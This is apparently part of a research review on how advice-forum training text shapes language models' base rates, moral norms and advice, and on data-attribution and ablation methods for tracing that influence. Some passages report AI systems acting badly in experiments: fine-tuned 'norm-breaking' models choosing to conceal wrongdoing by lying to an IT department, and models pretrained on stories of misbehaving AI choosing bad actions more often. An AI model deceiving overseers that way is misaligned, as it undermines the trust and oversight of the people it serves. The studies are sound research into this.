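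In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) offer some indirect evidence that skewed text leads to skewed estimates. They gave four models survey answers from 64,000 people in 64 countries and had the models predict each person's life satisfaction on a ten-point scale. The predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a standard statistical regression. The models' errors tended to be larger in countries where fewer people use the internet, which presumably contribute less training text. But those countries are also poorer and differ in other ways that could make life satisfaction harder to predict.

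The models also exaggerated how much unemployment and poor health reduce life satisfaction. The researchers suggest that public discussion emphasises the misery of losing a job, and that models reproduce this emphasis. People who cope well with unemployment have less reason to write about it. But the models underestimated how much satisfaction varies with income, so a general pessimistic bias can't explain all their errors.

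The same study suggests how an error about one situation might spread to another. The researchers put made-up findings into the prompt, for example that one absurd experience raises life satisfaction and another lowers it. They then asked about experiences whose wording fell between the two. Predictions from three of the four models changed gradually with the wording. If models generalise from training text in a similar way, stories about partners who pretend to forget things because they are having an affair could affect predictions about partners who are merely forgetful. The experiment used text in the prompt, so it doesn't establish that training has this effect.

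No published test seems to measure models' estimates of how common relationship or family problems are. The nearest tasks in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* concern depression, drug use and debt. Data on forums are easier to find. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) reports that 8% of posts in a collection from r/relationship_advice were about controlling behaviour. The share was 28% among posts where at least 70% of the relevant comments favoured leaving. A model that learned mainly from the threads with the clearest advice could therefore encounter posts about controlling behaviour more than three times as often as one that learned from all the threads.

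Testing which base rates a model has learned would be easy because some of the survey figures already exist. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 21% of people in relationships said they argue at least once a week. Researchers could ask a model for the percentage among all couples, couples in forum posts and couples who ask a chatbot for advice. A model that distinguishes the three populations should give three different answers. The researchers could then describe a couple who argue every week, ask for advice, and see whether the model treats the arguments as ordinary or as a warning sign. A model that answers 21% for all couples but still recommends leaving the relationship would be stating the base rate without applying it in its advice.

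## Which norms models learn

To advise someone whose partner forgot an anniversary, a chatbot needs both accurate base rates and an injunctive norm, in this case a view of what partners owe each other and which responses are fair. Advice forums are full of such views, since nearly every reply approves or disapproves of somebody.

### How text conveys a norm

Verdicts convey norms most directly. Learning which details change a commenter's verdict on r/AmITheAsshole, such as a broken promise or an earlier warning, helps a model predict the verdict and so lowers its loss. In the process, the model learns what the commenters approve of.

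The reasons commenters give for their verdicts can extend a norm to other situations. Suppose a woman refuses to let her mother-in-law stay for two weeks, and a commenter says she did nothing wrong because "your house, your rules". Although the verdict is only about that visit, the reason also fits stories about dogs, smoking and adult children who move back home. A model that has learned the reason could apply it to a quarrel that no forum has discussed.

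Posters also convey norms that they never argue for. "He didn't even text me" implies that a text is the least a partner should do, and commenters may dispute everything else in the post but not that assumption. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state precisely, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. It proposes that explicit norms work through words that a mind or model then continues, while implicit norms are already part of the network that produces the continuation. A model trained on thousands of complaints about partners who didn't text might therefore treat not texting as a fault without stating a rule about it.

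Pretraining alone can teach norms. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) reported a "moral direction" in the internal representations of BERT, an early language model. A phrase's position along this direction correlated well with people's opinions of right and wrong. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that base models already distinguish five kinds of moral concern, such as care and fairness. Neither study separated advice forums from the rest of the training text.

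### When a forum stands in for the public

An example with invented opinions about the mother-in-law's visit shows how a forum's norm can differ from the public's. Suppose 70% of people under 35 think the refusal is fine, but only 40% of older people do. If three in ten adults are under 35, 49% of all adults approve. In the survey of r/AmITheAsshole's readers, about 77% were under 35, and 63% of such a readership would approve. With 101 voters, approval would win more than 99% of the time. A model trained on the winning replies would therefore learn from almost unanimous support for the refusal, even though only about half the public approves of it.

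Researchers also sometimes treat the forum as if it represented the public. To test whether chatbots flatter their users, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) used 2,000 posts whose top comment blamed the writer. It calls these verdicts a "normative ground truth of human consensus". Most people might well agree with many of them, but each is one reply that self-selected readers liked.

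### Seven models judge the forum's dilemmas

If models simply absorbed the forum's norm, they should judge its posts as its users do. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) tested seven models on 10,826 posts from r/AmITheAsshole. The researchers chose posts from October 2022 to March 2023 to keep them out of the models' training data. Each model read the forum's definitions of its five verdicts, then gave a verdict and a one-paragraph reason. The top comment's verdict counted as the forum's.

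The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative number. The first two columns of figures below leave out verdicts that both sides were to blame, that nobody was, or that more information was needed. The last column compares a model's answers with its own answers to the same posts on other runs.

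| | Only the other side at fault | Only the writer at fault | α with Redditors | α with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redditors | 76.4% | 17.0% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 75.0% | 12.7% | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1% | 7.3% | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8% | 14.7% | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 79.2% | −0.29 | 0.37 |
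| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% | −0.52 | 0.71 |

GPT-4 came closest to the Redditors' verdicts, but its agreement score of 0.34 is low. Given how often each side used each verdict, that score means they agreed on roughly 73% of posts, compared with about 60% by chance. A program that always answered "not the asshole" would have agreed with the forum on 76%.

The models agreed with each other no better. The highest alpha between any two was 0.33, so most were far more consistent with themselves than with any other model. Similar web text apparently didn't give them all the same norm, unless later training and lack of skill obscured it. Llama 2 blamed only the writer in 79% of posts, which looks more like trouble with the labels than a harsh moral outlook. All seven models are now old, and the last three in the table were small even for their time.

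The more of the seven models cleared a writer of blame, the larger the share of forum commenters who had also cleared that writer.

One post shows how much a judgment can depend on something unstated. The writer's sister, who has social anxiety, asked her to buy emergency contraception because the shop kept it locked up and customers had to ask staff for it. The writer refused because she wanted her sister to learn to talk to strangers. The top commenter called this "dangerously stupid", because the pill mattered far more than the lesson. Most of the seven models produced answers that covered only anxiety and independence, and four labeled the writer not at fault.

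Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models' verdicts with the full spread of commenters' verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas from late 2024. They had GPT-4o-mini reword the posts and kept only those it no longer recognised as coming from r/AmITheAsshole. For each dilemma, they collected as many verdicts from a model as from commenters. The share of "acceptable" verdicts from the best GPT models differed from the commenters' share by 25 percentage points on average. The match was good when at least 90% of commenters agreed, but the gap grew to about 34 points when commenters split almost evenly.

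Models could show some of this gap without having learned a different norm. If commenters split evenly, a model that always gives the same verdict is off by 50 points, whichever verdict it gives. In the closest cases, even the best models often settled on a single answer, usually that the conduct was acceptable.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for commenters. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the commenters'. Copying the forum would not produce this fourfold difference, so if the models learned this emphasis partly from forums, something else must have strengthened it.

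### Whose estimates the models match

Galarnyk and colleagues asked which groups of people models resemble. They asked 11 models what share of people would agree with a rule, the same question workers had answered for Social Chemistry 101. They used 400 rules, each rated by 50 workers from a pool of 100. For each demographic group, they counted the steps on the answer scale between a model's answer and the group's most common answer. If a model chose "75%–90%" and the most common answer among women was "50%", the next option down, the distance was one.

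By age, nine of the eleven models were closest to workers aged 18 to 29 and the other two to those aged 30 to 39. By income, eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, and the other three to people earning under $30,000. Gender showed no clear pattern, as six models were closest to women and five to men. All eleven were closest to people who had never married and to people without children.

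This looks a lot like the readership of r/AmITheAsshole, but the evidence is limited. Only 26 workers were under 30, and only 15 were in the $75,000 to $100,000 bracket. Half the pool assessed each rule, so about seven or eight people from that bracket would have judged each one, and one different answer could change the bracket's most common answer. Closeness also did not rise steadily with income, since no model was closest to those earning over $100,000. The results for age, marriage and children overlap too, because young people are less likely to be married or have children.

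The workers hardly agreed with each other (alpha = −0.03), so differences between groups may be largely noise. They were also guessing at public opinion, so a model that matches young workers matches their guesses, which may differ from their own opinions.

### Which values win in a forced choice

In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied choices instead of verdicts. They took 5,728 dilemmas from r/AskWomenAdvice, r/AskMenAdvice and two forums about careers and friendship. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. The researchers used GPT-4o to name the main value behind each option, in this example fulfilment and stability. They then grouped the 2,288 resulting values under four headings: Exploration & Growth, Achievement & Impact, Security & Stability, and Benevolence & Connection.

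GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash then chose one option in every dilemma, without explanation. For each pair of values, the winning rate Rᵢⱼ is the share of dilemmas between i and j in which the model chose i. A value's overall rate is its average against the other three:

Rᵢ = (Rᵢⱼ + Rᵢₖ + Rᵢₗ) / 3

Benevolence & Connection had the lowest overall rate for all three models. Exploration & Growth had a higher rate on every forum, although the difference for DeepSeek on r/AskMenAdvice could have been due to chance. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged, so the models were not just picking the first option.

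The pattern fits the emphasis on autonomy that Russo and colleagues found. But Chen and colleagues had no human choices to compare with, so they can't show that models value connection less than Redditors or the public do. The selection of cases could also produce the result, because people whose friendships are going well rarely ask strangers whether to end them. If staying were the better option in only 35% of the friendships that people post about, a perfect adviser would choose connection 35% of the time and would appear biased against it. The forced choice also rules out intermediate options, such as talking to the friend first.

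### An experiment with inverted rules

To find out whether training data causes a model to learn a norm, researchers have to change the data. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) did this with rules about fairness and cheating from Social Chemistry 101. GPT-5 mini expanded the short situation behind each rule into a scenario of about 250 words and wrote an inverted version of the rule.

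The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B on each set of about 2,900 examples, producing a norm-following and a norm-breaking version of every model. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Each version then responded to 100 dilemmas built from two basic situations. In one, an AI assistant discovers a secret its user is keeping from a partner. In the other, it learns that favouritism decided who was selected at work. Each version had to choose whether to conceal or reveal the information and give a reason. Two researchers sorted 180 of each version's reasons without knowing which version had written them.

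With neutral instructions, the original LLaMA cited moral principles in 40% of these answers and safety rules or professional boundaries in another 40%. The norm-breaking version gave self-interested reasons, such as protecting a reputation, in 85% of its answers. The figure was about 65% for the norm-breaking Pixtral, though many of its answers were incoherent. Qwen changed less, and about 70% of its reasons were still moral.

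In one dilemma, a man called Dave was secretly mining cryptocurrency. The original LLaMA chose to tell the IT department because "honesty is the best policy". The norm-breaking version chose to claim that he was running a simulation, and gave his privacy and reputation as the reason.

Prompts could override the training in either direction. When prompted to be honest and fair, all three versions of LLaMA gave only moral reasons. With the opposite prompt, even the original version gave self-interested reasons 85% of the time.

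The experiment shows that a few thousand examples can change how a model justifies its choices, but not that ordinary forum text does the same during pretraining. A model sees fine-tuning examples last and unmixed with other text, whereas forum posts are a small part of the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. The inverted rules also came from a single language model, not a forum. Their scenarios were 2.3 times as long as the others and had a vocabulary 3.9 times as large, so the fine-tuned models may partly have copied a style.

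The original rules are much closer to what a forum contains, and training on them changed LLaMA less. This may be because such norms have little effect, or because the model had already learned them. Social Chemistry 101 came out in 2020, so it could have been in the pretraining data of all three models.

### Predicting what most people think

Models can estimate public norms very well when researchers ask them to. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. The participants, who also numbered 555, were all from the United States and were recruited for a balance of age, gender, education and politics. Each participant rated the appropriateness of 50 scenarios from 0 to 9, and each scenario received about 40 ratings.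 The models estimated the average rating for every scenario.

GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the average ratings by a mean of 0.68 points, and were closer than any participant's own ratings. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were each closer than at least 96% of participants, even when the researchers rounded the models' answers to whole numbers to match the format of the participants' ratings.

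The comparison favours the models, because they estimated the average while the participants gave their own ratings. Suppose half the participants rate a behaviour 3 and the other half rate it 7. The average is 5, so every participant is off by 2 points, even those who know how divided opinion is. A model that answers 5 has no error. Strimling and colleagues argue that people who rate appropriateness are already estimating a shared standard, but acknowledge that a fairer test would have people predict the average too.

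The models' estimates tracked the average ratings closely, with GPT-4.5's accounting for 89% of the variation. When the models erred, they tended to do so in the same direction. All four rated kissing at the cinema as more acceptable than Americans do, with estimates between 6.1 and 7.5 when the average was 4.6. The researchers suggest that books and films often show such kisses but rarely mention the people nearby who are annoyed by them. If so, the models learned this norm wrongly from unrepresentative text.

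The success doesn't extend to differences between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from GPT-5 and three newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with participants' ratings from 90 societies. The estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the ratings did. The participants were mostly students, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its accuracy.

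Models may also find some kinds of norm harder than others. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) tested how well models predict metanorms, which concern how to react when someone breaks a norm. For friends and acquaintances, models were more accurate at predicting what people would do than at predicting what people think should happen, which advice depends on heavily.

### Why good predictions need not lead to representative advice

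As with base rates, the form of a request can affect a model's answer. A model may respond to a story that ends with "what should I do?" as forum commenters would, because the story resembles a forum post, whereas a question about the average American's rating resembles a survey.

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of gap between learned and applied norms in three models, which it tested on 9,261 situations from 75 countries. One of the norms is that a host in Indonesia usually puts a birthday present aside to open later. When the prompt named no country, the models' free-form advice matched the documented norm in 40% to 52% of cases. Naming the country raised this by 14 to 23 percentage points, so the models had often learned the local norm but didn't apply it unless the prompt named the country.

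Instead, the models applied norms closer to those of English-speaking countries. When no country was named, their advice matched the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country cut this gap to between 7 and 9 points. Eriksson and colleagues found a similar default in the four models they tested. When no society was named, three gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth's ratings were second closest to its US estimates. Web text in general could produce this default, so the default isn't evidence that advice forums are responsible.

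The wording of a question can also change which norm a model uses. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) scored how well models separate what people should get from what they are likely to get. When the researchers removed "likely" from the question about likely outcomes, the score of GPT-OSS 120B fell from 0.51 to 0.06, because its answers moved towards what would be fair. Other models' scores fell by 0.16 to 0.28. People who ask for advice seldom word their questions this precisely. "Is it normal to be this upset about an anniversary?" could be a question about how most people feel or a request for approval.

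Even a model that represented public opinion perfectly would have to turn it into one piece of advice. If 55% of people would forgive a partner and 45% would not, a chatbot that always recommends forgiveness follows the majority but makes opinion look unanimous. Departing from the majority may also be justified, since what most people approve of isn't always good for the person asking.

Users can supply a narrow norm themselves. When Arif and colleagues named a country in the prompt but stated the opposite of its documented norm, the share of advice that matched the real norm fell to between 16% and 43%. All three models did worse than when the prompt contained no cultural information. Blocking the false statement inside two of the models restored their accuracy almost completely, so they had not lost the correct norm. Someone who tells a chatbot that any decent partner remembers an anniversary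 may therefore get advice based on that rule, even if the model could have reported that most people are more forgiving.

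## Tracing advice to training documents, and reweighting them

Training on advice forums could explain some of the errors in models' base rates and norms, but so could training on textbooks, novels and blogs. Data attribution methods are meant to distinguish these causes by estimating how much each training document contributed to a given output.

### What attribution has to establish

Suppose a chatbot advises someone to leave a partner who forgot their anniversary. To tell whether forum threads with the same advice caused this, we need to know whether the chatbot's advice would have been different if those threads had been absent from its training data, or rarer in it. Such threads are easy to find, but finding them doesn't establish that they caused the advice.

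*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three versions of this question. Let θ be the model's weights after training, and f(θ) the behaviour of interest, here the probability that the model advises leaving.

- Removing a document z changes the behaviour by f(θ₋z) − f(θ), where θ₋z are the weights that training without z would produce.
- Reweighting z slightly, so that it counts as 1 + ε documents, changes the behaviour at the rate ∂f/∂ε, measured at ε = 0.
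- Replacing the whole mixture of sources w with another mixture w′ changes it by f(θ_w′) − f(θ_w).

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Suppose 10,000 threads recommend leaving a forgetful partner, and any 100 of them would be enough to teach a model this advice. Removing any single thread would have no effect, but removing all 10,000 would change the model's advice. A method that scores documents one at a time would give every thread a score near zero.

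A chatbot with web access can link to a page that supports its advice, but the link doesn't show which training documents shaped that advice. The model might have given the same advice without ever having trained on the linked page.

### Matching text

The cheapest approach is to look for pieces of the answer in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. It takes a model's response and returns documents that share exact wording with it, in five steps:

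1. It finds every stretch of the response that occurs word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence, and it doesn't count if it lies inside a longer match.
2. It keeps the least probable stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. To estimate how probable a stretch is, it multiplies the frequencies of its tokens, which favours long stretches and unusual words.
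3. For each stretch, it retrieves up to ten documents that contain it, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard measure of shared distinctive words, by comparing each one with the user's question and the response.

The search is fast because the system keeps a sorted index of the training data, so it can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. Tracing a response of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average. The system needs 40 terabytes of fast storage but no graphics processors. It also needs access to all the training data, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

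Exact matching misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on computer code with renamed variables. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents share. Advice is even easier to reword than code, since every couple has different names, ages and grievances.

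The matching documents may have little to do with the answer. When GPT-4o rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, the top document for each response averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50.

### Where OLMo 2's moral reasoning matches its training data

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to moral reasoning in *One Model, Many Morals*. They had OLMo-2-32B judge moral dilemmas and explain its judgments, then traced 26,382 of its English answers. Of the matching documents, 96.4% came from pretraining, 0.8% from midtraining and 2.8% from post-training.

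By these percentages, pretraining produced 34 times as many matches as post-training, but it also supplied far more documents. Of the model's 3,164 million training documents, 3,081 million came from pretraining and only 1.7 million from post-training. If the matches had fallen on documents at random, 97.4% would have come from pretraining and 0.05% from post-training. Per document, post-training therefore produced about 50 times as many matches as pretraining.

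That ratio doesn't measure influence either. Post-training data contains many worked answers, and the model was writing them too, so the two would share phrases such as "Step 1:" regardless of what the model had decided. Farid and colleagues make a similar point about the format of the later training data.

Only about 3.1% of the tokens in the English answers overlapped with the retrieved passages. Of this overlap, 86% was in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% was in the decisions. The overlap was the same for correct and incorrect answers. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model generalises from many sources instead of reproducing memorised judgments. This is plausible, although the 3.1% leaves out common phrases, which the system discards in its second step.

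None of the ten pages that most often matched English answers came from an advice forum. They included a textbook chapter on ethical decision-making in management, a debate about utilitarianism and several pages of a pastor's blog. This is weak evidence that forums are unimportant. Some test questions draw on ethical theories, so the answers shared vocabulary with texts about ethics. The ranking also treats each page separately, so a forum with a million threads could supply a large share of the matches without any one thread reaching the top ten.

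OLMo 2 may also be a poor model for studying Reddit's influence. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the model's pretraining sources as a web crawl, code, academic papers, mathematics and encyclopaedic text. There is no separate Reddit collection like the one in Dolma, so any Reddit threads would have come from the crawl.

Even a relevant match isn't evidence that the document caused the model's answer. A model could have learned the phrase "communication is key" from thousands of pages, but the system displays only ten. Its advice to leave could also have come from threads that share no unusual wording with the answer. Matlin and colleagues cite research on factual questions in which documents influenced a model's answer without stating the fact. Liu and colleagues warn against treating matches as causes, as do Farid and colleagues.

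### A distorted picture of survey respondents

Researchers have also used OLMoTrace to look for the origin of a specific error. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, used profiles of 1,571 people from three surveys about false claims, two in the United States and one in South Korea. They had models predict how much each person believed the claims and how willing the person was to share them.

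The simulated answers were far more predictable than the human ones. Belief and willingness to share had correlations of 0.34 to 0.61 in the human answers, depending on the survey, and 0.74 to 0.96 in the simulated ones. The profiles explained 4% to 23% of the variation in the human answers, but 58% to 87% in the simulated ones. Some of this increase comes from averaging the answers of several models, which removes random variation. The simulated answers also depended heavily on attitudes such as trust in science and hardly at all on a person's social contacts, though both mattered in the human data. Averaging is less likely to explain this error.

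The researchers then used OLMoTrace to retrieve 187 passages from OLMo's training data that connect misinformation with people's characteristics. Trust in science, social media use and health literacy came up often, and these were among the characteristics the models had overweighted. This fits the idea that models exaggerate the explanations people write about most, though Choi and colleagues claim no causal link. Anyone who searches for passages connecting misinformation with a characteristic will find some, and the distorted answers were averages over many models with different training data.

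A model could make a similar error in personal advice by treating one detail as more revealing than it is. In the earlier example, 5% of forgotten anniversaries came with serious trouble, and a distant partner was three times as common in troubled relationships. Even with its base rate corrected, a model that treated this detail as ten times as common would put the probability of serious trouble at 34% instead of 14%.

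### Influence functions

Gradient-based methods estimate a document's effect without training the model again. The best known is the influence function. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

influence(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Here z is a training document, z_test is the advice to be explained, θ̂ is the set of trained weights, and L is the training loss. The gradient ∇L lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The Hessian H is a table of second derivatives, showing how each of these rates, averaged over the training data, changes as each weight changes. H⁻¹ is its inverse, and the raised T means the formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

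To derive the formula, suppose training minimises the average loss over n documents plus ε times the loss on z. At the minimum, the total gradient is zero. If ε rises slightly from zero, the weights must move at the rate −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂) to keep the gradient at zero. Multiplying this rate by the gradient of the loss on the advice gives the rate at which that loss changes. A negative score means giving z more weight makes the advice more probable. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n.

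A model with a single weight shows that this method can be accurate for removing one document but inaccurate for removing many. Suppose the model has to learn what share of 1,000 posts are severe, and 300 of them are. Each post counts as 1 if it is severe and 0 if not, and training minimises half the average squared difference between the weight and these values. The best weight is then 0.3, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing one severe post would lower the weight by 0.7 / 1,000, or 0.0007, which is almost exactly right. Adding up this prediction for all 300 severe posts gives a fall of 0.21, to 0.09, but a model trained without those posts would learn a weight of 0.

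Nobody can compute the formula exactly for a large language model. H has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with 32 billion weights would need about 10²¹ entries. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats parts of the network separately and describes each part of H with much smaller tables. Simpler methods leave out H and compare the two gradients directly. *TRAK* (2023) introduced a method for large models that compresses the gradients before comparing them. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) explains another method, MAGIC, which works backwards through the whole training process. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, but developers of large models usually stop earlier.

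The result is a positive or negative score for every document. Even the simpler versions require a gradient for each scored document, which is why Liu and colleagues call influence functions intractable for trillions of tokens. Schoenegger and Roth used models with at most 8 billion parameters and traced only their fine-tuning data.

The scores also depend on the quantity they are meant to explain. The loss on a complete answer covers every word, including stock phrases like "I'm sorry to hear that". For advice, a better quantity would be the difference between the log-probabilities of "leave him" and "talk to him" after the same story, because the subtraction cancels much of what the two answers share.

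This kind of refinement mattered in a study of toxic text by Coalson and colleagues, described by Matlin and colleagues. The researchers ranked a small model's training documents by their influence on its toxic output. Discarding the top 10% reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Discarding half reduced it by 33%, but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores had combined the effects of toxic passages with the effects of common words and odd tokens in harmless documents. The researchers then subtracted the gradients for non-toxic text and penalised about 2% of tokens instead of deleting documents, which reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. Forum threads often contain both harsh and patient replies, so a single score for a whole thread could hide two opposite effects.

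### When the methods disagree

The choice of attribution method would matter less if different methods identified the same documents. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. Together, the methods used gradients, the model's internal states, shared words, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent a text's meaning.

Gradient-based rankings had almost no correlation with embedding-based rankings. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, an easier task where guessing is right half the time. Only methods of the same kind consistently predicted each other with more than 75% accuracy. Between different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used embeddings.

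In individual cases, the researchers found that rankings based on shared words often reflected instructions repeated across many prompts. The other kinds of method sometimes grouped texts by their function, for instance placing refusals of unsafe requests near statements about a model's knowledge cutoff. For advice about a forgotten anniversary, word matching might therefore return other threads about anniversaries, while gradient-based methods might return replies that tell someone to quit a job.

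The study measured how much the methods agree, so it doesn't establish which one is right. Schoenegger and Roth warn that people could choose a method because it supports the claim they want to make. When methods disagree this much, people who want to blame a forum and people who want to defend it might both find a ranking to cite.

Matlin and colleagues propose using attribution to suggest hypotheses that developers then test. A ranking of documents applies only to the model it came from, but a property the top documents share may also matter for other models. In advice text, that property might be a habit of diagnosing someone's character from a single incident. A developer could train a model on new text with fewer replies that do this, then check the model's advice and its other abilities.

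Matlin and colleagues argue that this approach should be compared with cheaper ways of choosing training text at the same total cost, including the cost of discovering the property. They report no experiments of their own, and they say their position fails if the cheaper methods work equally well. For now, attribution is a reasonable way to decide which forum text to test, but a poor substitute for testing it.

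### Training again on different data

The most direct way to measure how particular documents affect a model is a data ablation. Researchers prepare two training sets that differ only in those documents, train a model on each in the same way, and compare the results. *Dolma* (2024) describes ablations with models of 1.2 billion parameters, which the developers stopped training after at most 150 billion tokens because complete runs would have cost too much.

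In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale to test whether text about AI affects how models behave. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on 50 billion more. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. The models then chose between good and bad behavior in scenarios about AI assistants.

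The base model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text reduced this to 31%. Adding synthetic stories about well-behaved AI, at about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%, while adding the same amount about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. The stories about well-behaved AI still had a large effect on questions for which the researchers had written no matching stories, but those about badly behaved AI had no effect on these questions.

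This experiment shows that text on one subject can change how a model behaves, even when that text is a small part of the pretraining data. It also shows that changing only one thing is hard, since the filter flagged 9.3% of the data and the researchers filled the gap by repeating other documents. A filter for relationship advice would have similar side effects and would miss stories retold elsewhere.

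*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a design that lets a developer switch off a chosen training source after training, which might avoid some of the cost. If the developer had marked the advice forums as a source, the same model could answer a question with and without them. But the developer has to plan this before training. Removing knowledge from an ordinary model afterwards is less reliable, because the model can sometimes reconstruct it from related facts.

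Fine-tuning takes even less compute, and it has provided the closest controlled test of how descriptions of people affect what a model assumes about them. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) generated four sets of documents from the same 1,625 scenarios about people using AI, then fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-32B on each set. The sets differed mainly in the motive they attributed to users: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate personal goals, or simply finishing a task.

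The copy trained on exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. In one request for advice, a woman didn't feel like helping her husband negotiate a discount on a car repair after doing a great deal for him that year. The original model described her as unappreciated and seeking balance, but the copy trained on exploitative users described her as using the task "as a tool for emotional leverage".

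When documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the fine-tuning tokens and web text made up the rest, the model endorsed the claim that users are mostly exploitative 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after fine-tuning on web text alone. Gloomy stories about misfortunes that were nobody's fault did not make the model suspicious of users.

These results seem to conflict with those of Plečko and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on thousands of stories with realistic frequencies barely improved models' base rates. The reason may be that the documents Kumar and colleagues used state the users' motive as fact, whereas the earlier stories left the model to infer a frequency from individual cases. *Assert, don't describe* similarly found that, for animal welfare, moral and evaluative statements changed a model's reasoning more than concrete descriptions of the same scenes.

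If the same is true of advice forums, the replies may influence a model's beliefs more than the posts do, because a reply to a post about one forgotten anniversary can make a general claim, such as "Men who forget anniversaries have already checked out." Nobody has tested this on forum text. The documents about AI users were synthetic and were introduced after pretraining, like the inverted rules in *Follow the Norm*, so the experiment can't show how strongly ordinary threads affect a model during pretraining.

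### The experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive test would be to train matched models with advice forums kept, removed or reweighted in the training data, then ask each model for base rates and for advice. No published study seems to have done this.

The nearest existing resource is the set of models from *DataDecide*. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained these models on 25 versions of pretraining data, including Dolma with and without its Reddit collection. The largest have 1 billion parameters and were each trained on up to 100 billion tokens, three times with different random seeds. The researchers evaluated the models only on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, none of which tests advice or estimates of how common relationship problems are.

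Since the models are public, researchers could run the missing tests without training anything. Models this small give poor advice, but researchers could compare the probabilities they assign to "leave him" and "talk to him" after the same story. The effect would have to be fairly large to detect. On the benchmarks, results from different seeds varied with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points, so with three runs on each side, a difference of less than about 3 points could easily be chance. Removing all of Reddit also removes its discussions of cooking, computers and other topics, so any difference might have nothing to do with advice.

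A purpose-built experiment could separate these causes with five versions of the training data:

| Version | Change to the training data | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | None | The starting point for comparison |
| Removed | Other web text replaces the advice forums | The overall effect of the forums |
| Other forums | Threads on hobbies and computers replace them | Whether forum style alone has an effect |
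| Posts only | Other web text replaces the replies | Whether the effect comes from situations or answers |
| Reweighted | Severe posts count less, ordinary ones more | Whether the mix of situations matters |

Every version would need the same number of tokens, the same post-training and at least three random seeds. If each run took as much compute as Tice and colleagues report, 15 runs would take about 300,000 hours on H100 chips. Changing only the midtraining data would take much less compute, and in their experiments, stories about well-behaved AI gave most of their benefit even when added only at that stage. But this would test the effect of training on forum text late, after the model has already learned from other forum text.

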